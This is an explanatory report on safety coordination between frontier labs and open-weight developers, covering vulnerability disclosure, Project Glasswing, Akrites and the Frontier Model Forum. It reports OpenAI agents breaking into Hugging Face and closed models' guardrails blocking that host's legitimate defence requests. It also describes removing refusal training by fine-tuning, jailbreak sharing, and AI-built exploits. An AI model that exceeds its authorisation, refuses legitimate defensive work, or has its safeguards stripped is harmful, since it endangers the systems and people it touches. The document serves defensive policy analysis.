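# Safety coordination between frontier AI labs and open-source developers

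## The parties, what links their safety, and what makes coordination tractable

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Most keep their best models closed, so customers use them over the internet without having a copy. Open-source developers publish their work for anyone to download, run and change. Safety coordination between them means any arrangement, formal or loose, in which people on both sides change what they do to reduce a risk that neither side could reduce as well alone. A testing tool that a lab puts online counts as coordination only once open-source developers use it or help improve it.

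### Three groups under one name

"Open-source developers" covers people who do quite different work.

Open-weight developers train AI models and publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. They include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team in China, and Mistral in France. They can offer frontier labs research material, because some safety research needs direct access to weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does some of that research, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Open-weight developers can also offer to take care over what they release, which probably matters more to the labs. In return, they mostly need testing experience. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found wide differences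 between developers. Mistral, for example, had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing.

Maintainers look after ordinary open-source software such as curl, OpenSSL or the Linux kernel. A lab can offer them flaws found by its models, and sometimes the repairs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, recounts that in the summer of 2024 an AI agent in a challenge set by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a flaw in the open-source database SQLite 3 on its own. Only maintainers can decide whether a patch goes into the project, and then ship it. They need time to do so, and open-weight models are reducing the time they have. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model turned Firefox security fixes that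 were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Hosts store the models, and toolmakers write the programs that people use to run, test and protect them. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest host, by July 2025. A host sees which models circulate and can take down those that someone has altered for harm. Toolmakers can supply defences. Cisco, for example, has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

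In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the model host Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their guardrails blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese trade-press summary of work by the analyst firm RedMonk. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, instead. Hosts need labs to have some way to recognise a defender in an emergency, so that safeguards against attackers don't also block the victim.

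Several of the biggest companies release both closed and open models. Google DeepMind sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of Gemma, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Meta built a large following with its downloadable Llama models, then offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. Their political positions are mixed too. When Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models in July 2026, Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but signed a day later, @IT reports. So a "lab" and an "open developer" are often the same company, and a safety team there may already know both kinds of release.

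### Open weights are not open source

Open-source software comes with its source code, which lets anyone rebuild the program, and a licence that puts few limits on its use. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and data as well as the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) ranks levels of access from closed to open. It starts with models that no outsider can use, followed by chat apps, programming interfaces, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) on the company's own servers. The more open levels are downloadable weights, then weights with data and code under restrictions, and finally all three without restrictions.

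Most "open" models release only their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's standard definition. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

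Flaws are harder to fix in open-weight models than in open-source software. When somebody finds a flaw in curl, a maintainer can rewrite the faulty lines. Bad behaviour in an open-weight model can't be traced to specific lines, so the developer has to train the model again, and outsiders without the data will struggle to work out where the behaviour came from. Licences are a weak substitute for control, since a developer may be unable to stop a use that the licence forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

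### What a developer gives up on release

Two facts about released weights shape every form of coordination that involves them.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from its own site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or re-uploaded. The provider of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. This problem is milder for ordinary software, because most users of a flawed library want the repaired version, while a person who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to want a safer one.

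Users can also train the safeguards out of an open model. A closed developer can monitor conversations, run classifiers that catch dangerous requests and ban accounts because it controls access to the model. Releasing the weights removes those protections and leaves mainly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI describes this training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. Researchers have measured how easy it is to reverse and have looked for training methods that resist it. Özcan and colleagues point to evidence that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

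Together these facts make the release decision unusually important. A developer can test, delay, filter or cancel before release, but afterwards the developer depends on hosts, users and whoever defends the systems that a misused model might attack.

### How far behind open models are

How much that matters depends on how capable the released models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was around three months, so these figures do not show open models steadily catching up.

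In July 2026, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, which require attacks with many steps (32 in the network that AISI describes most fully), it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It also thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

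Later estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. The newest figures for general ability are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures a model's lag at release as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

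A lag in months shows when a closed model reached a given level, but not how much better the newest closed models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly below the strongest closed American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about that model. The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two,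 though it acknowledges that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private ones. These measures all count from a closed model's release, but the lab may have had the ability in private for some time before that.

Even if the gap were twice as large, a capability that a lab restricts today might be downloadable within a year, and perhaps much sooner. The best example so far is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release and gave to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which came out in August, built complete exploits in 50 of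 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Those tests are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Barry's broader index also seems less dramatic, since six to seven months before an August release is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But whether GLM-5.3 matches the restricted model or falls somewhat short, the restriction gave a head start of only months. AISI calls this interval preparation time. In the cyber case, its value depends on how many flaws the labs report and how many the maintainers repair before the ability to exploit them spreads.

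### Giving and holding back

In some forms of coordination, a party provides something, such as a software fix, a testing tool, or a report of an attack. In others, it delays or cancels a release.

A safety contribution, such as repairing a software library, keeps most of its value even if other developers contribute nothing. Withholding a model is less reliable, because another developer may publish a similar one. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, in which it deliberately fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI learned something about its own model, but the delay can have done little to keep that level of capability out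 of circulation.

OpenAI's reasoning for eventually releasing gpt-oss makes restraint harder still. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is sensible for a single decision. But each developer can point to the last one's model to justify its own, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. A developer that wants to stop this sequence has to accept a disadvantage that its competitors do not face.

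Many arrangements combine a gift with restraint. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and delays publication until a fix or an agreed date. Project Glasswing paired a restricted release with access for defenders. It is usually more useful to identify which part of an arrangement is a gift and which is restraint than to classify the whole as one or the other. A delay may also serve commercial rather than safety purposes. @IT, again drawing on RedMonk, reports that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement.

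### Five tests of tractability

A form of coordination is tractable to the extent that additional effort is likely to establish it and keep it working. Tractability is separate from importance, since an arrangement could prevent great harm and still be too hard to achieve. The five tests below are this reference's own and not an established standard.

1. Does a party gain from taking part even if the others stay out? If so, one company can start, and the arrangement survives when another leaves. If not, everybody has a reason to wait.
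2. Does partial participation lower the risk? This is a question about effects, where the previous one is about motives. Vaccination protects people at half coverage, while a sea wall with one gap protects hardly anyone.
3. Does the law allow it? Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on, and governments may restrict dealings with foreign developers.
4. Can outsiders see whether a party has done its part? Özcan and colleagues complain that companies' safety frameworks often fail here, because nobody outside can check whether a company follows its own.
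5. Does a body with staff and money run it? Somebody has to answer reports, keep contacts current and chase people who have gone quiet. An understanding between two engineers can end when one of them changes jobs.

The answers can't simply be added up, because a legal bar can stop an arrangement that does well on everything else, while a missing secretariat may only mean that someone has to pay for one. Being able to see whether a party is keeping its commitments matters most where it could profit by secretly breaking them, and much less where it would act the same way without being asked. Some answers are also easier to change than others. Funders can hire staff and legislators can write an exemption, but whether partial participation helps depends mostly on the risk itself, which extra effort can do little to change.

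## Finding and repairing flaws in open-source software

Frontier labs run on the same open-source software as banks and hospitals. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes these projects as supporting much of the internet and much of the company's own infrastructure. A lab that helps repair one of them makes itself safer, even if no other lab does the same.

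Maintainers need help because AI models now find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, and attackers have AI models too. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2026 that at least one hostile operation could turn a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Often only one person is defending a project. Higgins recounts in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that many projects begin when a developer solves their own problem, and nobody plans for businesses to depend on the result.

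### One flaw from discovery to installation

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder usually publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows this convention. In 2026 it reported a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that went through the whole process, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) gives most of the dates.

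Finding flaws in open-source software has become cheaper than repairing them, and AI labs do the finding. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel and found 2,300 candidate bugs, of which it reproduced 1,700, for about $1.2 million in usage credits.

Someone must then check that each flaw is real, work that Anthropic shares with six independent security firms. They reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, and look for an existing fix before writing to the maintainer. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. Most findings stall at this stage. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that only about a tenth of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer nearly five months after Project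 Glasswing began.

The checker should also find out whether anyone else has reported the flaw, which is difficult because finders keep unpatched flaws secret from each other as well as from attackers. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. During the ten days of OpenAI's kernel run, other contributors patched more than 100 other kernel bugs of the same general type, so a lot of people were evidently searching the same code.

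The finder then reports the flaw privately, usually to an address the project keeps for security matters. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the networking flaw. If a project does not reply within about two weeks, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, may take on the case.

The maintainer then writes a patch or reviews one that came with the report. The fix for the networking flaw changed only four lines, but even with a fix that short, someone who knows the code has to be confident that it works and breaks nothing else. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

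When the patch is ready, the maintainer releases it "upstream", in the original public project that everyone else takes the code from. The kernel developers released fixed versions in mid-October. From that day, an attacker could compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw. But most servers get their kernel from a distributor, and on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed theirs as vulnerable. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, was already seeing scans that seemed to target the flaw, although Hackaday knew of no mass attacks. Once the distributor releases its update, each operator still has to install it.

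Software that contains a copy of other software takes even longer to fix. In October, OpenAI researchers discovered a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites, and the PHP project released its fix on 21 October. Five days later, a security firm reported that attackers had used the flaw, together with a kernel bug, to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The firewalls' management pages run PHP, but few owners would think to check a firewall for a PHP flaw. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaw became public, and could not tell how the attacker had learned the details.

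### The load on maintainers

Maintainers complained about AI-written bug reports well before Mythos Preview. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless machine-written ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By the spring the reports had improved, and Stenberg had come to see some value in the tools. Maintainers now struggle with the number of reports that deserve an answer, because a plausible report may take days, whereas they can delete nonsense after a glance.

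In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed researchers who run the same AI tools separately and so report the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said in August that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine.

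Removing duplicate reports before maintainers see them could more than halve the rate at which such a project's backlog grows. If 70 reports arrive each month and the maintainers can deal with 30, the backlog grows by 40 a month. The figure of 30 is an assumption, and some of OpenSSL's 70 messages are only enquiries. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the clearing house Akrites, estimates that about 30% of the reports it has received are duplicates. With that share removed, 49 reports would reach the maintainers each month and the backlog would grow by 19.

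The table also includes a case in which ready-made patches raise the maintainers' capacity by half. The last column assumes that reports are handled in order of arrival and shows how long it takes before a new report has to wait more than 90 days, the usual limit before a flaw is made public.

| Case | Reports arriving per month | Reports handled per month | Backlog growth per month | Backlog after a year | Months until the wait passes 90 days |
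|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything arrives | 70 | 30 | 40 | 480 | about 2 |
| Duplicates removed | 49 | 30 | 19 | 228 | about 5 |
| Duplicates removed and patches supplied | 49 | 45 | 4 | 48 | about 34 |

Removing duplicates gives this project less than three extra months. Without extra capacity, the backlog would stop growing only if 57% of the reports were duplicates. That share may occur in a few popular projects, but it is well above Robinson's estimate.

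The calculation also assumes that a duplicate takes as much work as a new report. If the maintainers could recognise a duplicate in a fifth of the time, the backlog would at first grow by the equivalent of only 23 reports a month, and filtering would save about four. Duplicates written by language models probably take longer than that to recognise. On the oss-security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), David A. Wheeler quoted a warning from Akrites that a popular library can receive one flaw "described five different ways from five reporters in one week". A maintainer may have to analyse all five reports to learn that they describe the same flaw.

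### What the labs give defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products and systems, and Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. longform.social reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

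The project has worked best where paid engineers receive the findings. Mozilla, which employs the core developers of Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. Corporate customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. Anthropic says open-source projects are slower mostly because their fixes usually wait for volunteers. Firefox is also open source, so staffing seems to matter more here than whether the code is public.

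Volunteer projects have moved much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97, or 6%. Among 530 that Anthropic counted as high or critical, they had patched 75, or 14%. In the Linux Foundation (2026) announcement of Akrites, the chief executive of Endor Labs, a security vendor, claimed that projects across the wider field had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated flaws found in recent months. The claim came without a dataset, and Endor Labs sells products for this problem, but Anthropic's figures make it believable.

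In May, Anthropic offered three explanations: most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details.

Garrity's later check gives Schneier some support. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, so this is also a vendor's analysis, though it uses Anthropic's published ledger. Nearly five months in, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not confirmed fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. By then the 90 days had run out, or very nearly, for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had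 disclosed by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes were in that group, only about a quarter of it had been fixed. Overload therefore looks like a better explanation for the unfixed flaws than the 90 days not having run out.

The ledger also suggests that the reports overstate the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Stenberg had a similar experience with curl, where three of Mythos's five findings were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a confirmed vulnerability. Maintainers who have to handle urgent reports first lose a good deal of time if half the urgent labels are wrong.

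OpenAI's programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, began in the same spring and give approved defenders the company's strongest cyber models. maxrave.dev's *OpenAI expands Daybreak as Patch the Planet and new cyber tooling spread* summarises a June update in which OpenAI kept GPT-5.5-Cyber on limited release to trusted defenders. The company has since committed $1 billion to Daybreak access and lists open-source maintainers among its priority groups. Maintainers can apply for model access, funding or both, but The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* notes that an application guarantees neither.

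Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak for open-source projects, started on 22 June with the security firm Trail of Bits. It was designed in response to the overload. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. They then check every finding by hand, remove duplicates, correct the severity and write patches in the project's preferred form. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure. According to Trail of Bits, selected projects get a week of a security engineer's time. OpenAI adds ChatGPT Pro accounts, usage credits and conditional access to its code-security tool.

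The first participants included curl, Python and the Go project. In the first week, the engineers filed 51 issues and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI reports that the projects accepted dozens of patches. These are the partners' own figures, but anyone can check an accepted patch in a public project, so it is much easier to verify than a count of undisclosed findings.

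A Firefox flaw found by OpenAI provides unusually good evidence that such repairs stop real attacks. OpenAI found the flaw during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. Several teams had probably found the same flaw independently, and attackers could have found it too.

Patch the Planet's weakness is its small scale. It gives each project a week of an engineer's time, which works for a few dozen projects, but Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000. OpenAI's October kernel run also produced findings far faster than any team could review them by hand. OpenAI says it is reporting those bugs to the kernel community and submitting patches, starting with the most critical.

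### Akrites

The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other projects, launched Akrites on 25 June 2026. The founding members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Red Hat, as well as the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, several security vendors and the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language. According to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), each member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee that depends on its tier. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security work on critical projects, provided the initial funding.

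The Akrites founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, argues for a single clearing house. When dozens of companies scan the same library and each files a report, they overwhelm its maintainer. Each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw also makes a leak more likely. A shared response team could address both problems because it can compare confidential reports that the companies can't show each other.

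According to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*, all reports to Akrites start at TLP:RED, the strictest level of a standard scheme for marking who may see information. Only the team assigned to the case can open the report. That team checks it, filters out duplicates and works with the maintainers on a fix, which they receive on their own terms. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself.

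Little is known about how well Akrites works. In August, two months after the launch, Robinson told Poireault that it had already received thousands of reports, and the estimate of 30% duplicates comes from these. The team had a first draft of its software, which builds on CERT/CC's existing case-management platform and adds language models to spot duplicates and draft patches. Robinson planned a security audit and trial runs, then automated intake from September. The finished platform is to be free for anyone. Akrites does not appear to have published any count of repairs since then, so it still has to be judged mostly on its design and membership.

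The founders chose a demanding measure of success, the number of patches that operators install rather than the number that developers publish. The kernel and PHP cases suggest that this is the right measure, but the data is harder to collect because nobody has a list of everyone who runs a given library.

### Athena, Lightwell, OSERA and Gold Eagle

Companies and industry groups announced at least five such projects within about two months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One of them, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, is mainly for sharing safety and security tools.

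Athena, a coalition from the security company Chainguard, is the closest in purpose to Akrites but serves its members first. Members use restricted AI models to find flaws and pool what they find. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and gives members the repaired versions before disclosure, while security companies add temporary protections such as rules that detect an attack. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the public projects. In July, Chainguard said Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high severity. This count comes from the vendor and could be much larger than the number of fixes that public projects have accepted.

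Lightwell is a commercial service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for it. A customer who already has a report of a flaw submits it with the exact version of the affected software. Red Hat assesses the flaw, writes a fix for that version, coordinates with the public project and returns a signed, ready-to-install package. IBM also offers a more basic Lightwell service free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-governmental organisations and think tanks.

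The Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector set up OSERA, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, in June. The US government followed in July with Gold Eagle, a planned clearing house for flaws in open-source software and American critical infrastructure. It is supposed to involve the Treasury, the Department of Defense, the cybersecurity agency CISA and private companies, using existing government powers and money.

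### Who gets the fix first

Members pay for Akrites and Athena, and some of them may learn about a flaw before the public does. A Hacker News commenter interpreted the Akrites launch as a plan to build patches in private and share them with supporters first.

There is a good argument for some early access. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so a bank or power grid that has already installed the fix is safer, and so are its customers. Because intake is strictly confidential, membership alone does not let a company read new reports. But the founders promise to help critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit a flaw, and Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026) describes contact with affected organisations before public disclosure. Some outsiders will therefore know early, and by the founders' own reasoning each one makes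 a leak more likely. Akrites could answer much of the objection by publishing the rule for who qualifies, though the rule would be defensible only if it chose recipients by the harm an attack on them would cause rather than by membership tier.

Athena is harder to defend on this point, since members join partly to get repaired software before disclosure. Other suppliers are testing milder forms of early access. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets Ubuntu Pro customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them, so those customers get fixes sooner but accept more risk.

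Root.cz's *Evropská legislativa, síťové útoky i budování komunity, OpenAlt 2026* (2026) reports on a November talk by Jaroslav Řezník about the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with software in them. A draft standard under the Act would require suppliers to give users security patches free of charge, though this would not by itself determine who gets a patch first. The standard's final text is due in February 2027.

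A related worry is that private fixes may never reach the public project. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, warned at the Akrites launch that without coordination, fixes would scatter across different patches and "forks", separate copies of a project that develop on their own. Chainguard and Red Hat can reply that their processes both include coordinating with the public project. Many of Lightwell's customers also run old versions that the project may no longer repair, so a private fix for those versions does not leave public users worse off. For current versions, the useful evidence would be the time between the private and public releases. A gap of a few days would give members a short head start, but a gap of months would leave the public project's users exposed while people who could help them already had a working fix.

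### Too many clearing houses

A clearing house can remove only the duplicate reports it sees. If Athena, Akrites and Gold Eagle each receive the same flaw and contact the maintainer, the maintainer gets three reports of it. Albert Veli raised a version of this problem on the oss-security list, which Openwall archives. He thought that Akrites resembled the existing "distros" list, where Linux distributors privately prepare for coming disclosures, and feared that parallel processes would split the community. The reply on the list was that Akrites and "distros" work at different stages.

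Akrites should collect findings from both Athena and Lightwell before anyone approaches a maintainer. This is plausible because Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat are founding members of Akrites. But they also sell early or tailored repairs, and a finding loses some of its commercial value once it is shared. Whether they pass on everything promptly is probably the best single test of whether Akrites becomes the hub it is meant to be. Gold Eagle is less predictable, since a government agency may have its own reasons for deciding who learns of a flaw and when.

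### Unpaid work

The angriest objection comes from software maintainers. In a passage archived by Openwall, Eli Schwartz wrote on the oss-security list that if projects did not fix their code "fast enough", Akrites would declare itself the maintainer and publish its own version. Yves-Alexis (2026) quoted another complaint from the thread, that the Linux Foundation was offering to fork people's projects after 20 years of not supporting them financially, and asked for its source.

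Wheeler replied that the announcement limits the last-resort role to critical packages with no active maintainer. That corrects the claim about slow projects but doesn't settle who decides that a maintainer is inactive. A volunteer who misses two weeks of email may be on holiday. CERT/CC can reasonably help coordinate a case after two weeks of silence, because its involvement takes nothing away from the maintainer. Taking over releases needs a much longer wait and a way for a returning maintainer to take them back.

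The complaint about money is harder to answer. Glasswing's $4 million in donations is small beside its $100 million in credits for Anthropic's own models. For comparison, the 37 companies in the Open Source Pledge had paid maintainers and foundations $8.4 million by October 2026, according to Sentry's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*. Akrites' members mostly promise engineers rather than money. John Bambenek, a security practitioner quoted by ReversingLabs, welcomes this because it takes administrative work off volunteers.

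Large projects may need the money less. A commenter in the same Hacker News discussion replied that big technology companies already employ many core maintainers, and that paid staff do about 80% of Linux kernel development. The kernel's security list still became unmanageable, so salaries alone don't solve the problem.

Lending engineers to a project is also of limited help until its maintainers trust them. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, told Higgins that the tricky part, after finding a flaw and writing and testing a fix, is working with the existing project, because open source has always depended on trust. A maintainer can't safely accept a stranger's patch to an encryption library without understanding it, however good the stranger's employer. Paying an existing maintainer to work full time adds review capacity immediately, while a lent engineer may need months on one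 project before anybody trusts them to approve changes. Labs that want the flaws they find fixed would therefore do better to fund long placements and maintainers' wages than to send more engineers for a week.

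## Exchanging reports of threats, model flaws and incidents

Someone who finds a flaw in curl can report it privately to a maintainer, and both sides know roughly when the flaw will become public. AI companies have only begun to build similar channels for reporting flaws in their models, attacks on those models and accidents the models cause. The most developed channel connects a few large labs.

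### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Flaws in models. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from.
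- Threats to models, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate one, and the technical traces it leaves.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the ability to act without human control.

Only member firms of the Frontier Model Forum may send or receive reports. Six took part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns. All concern safety or security, such as improving tests, detecting misuse better, or fixing the recipient's own systems. A company may not, for example, study a rival's report for product ideas. These limits also help keep the exchange within competition law.

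Suppose Microsoft discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to produce detailed attack code. It can describe the technique to the people who build safeguards at the other five companies, who can try it on their own models and adjust their filters if it works. Before the agreement, the FMF did something similar informally when it alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

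In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, jailbreak collections and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the exchange to write guidance and assemble test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from a defender or an attacker. By May, the FMF said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms.

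Outsiders have to take this on trust. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, judged that the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear. The FMF's two later accounts do not include the number of reports, an example of a flaw that a recipient fixed, or how quickly warnings reach recipients. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But publishing the yearly number of reports and the typical time to a fix would give away very little, and would show how much the channel is used.

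### What reaches open-weight developers

Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open weights, so the developers of Gemma and gpt-oss may already benefit from the agreement. No private report is publicly known to have reached Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral or a host such as Hugging Face. In February 2026 the FMF planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it still described this expansion as future work.

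Members also have no obvious way to pass warnings to non-members, since none of the nine permitted purposes mentions doing so. If Meta's engineers received a jailbreak and found that it also worked on a DeepSeek model, the published terms would not clearly permit them to warn DeepSeek.

How much open-weight developers lose by missing a report depends on what it covers. Jailbreak reports matter less to them than to a closed lab, because people who can train out a model's safeguards don't need a clever prompt. Warnings about dangerous capabilities matter more. If a lab has learned that models of a certain strength begin to help with some weapon, an open-weight developer needs to know before releasing one. But the lab may least want to share this information with a competitor, because it reveals what the lab's unreleased models can do.

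Outsiders can read what the FMF and its members publish. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that the FMF shares information on capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website as well as through its private channel (Meserole, 2026). Public guidance arrives later than private reports and has to leave out sensitive details. Hugging Face would probably be a better first outsider to admit to the private channel than another frontier company. It could use threat reports to protect a platform that thousands of developers depend on, and it does not compete with the labs to train the most capable model.

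### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

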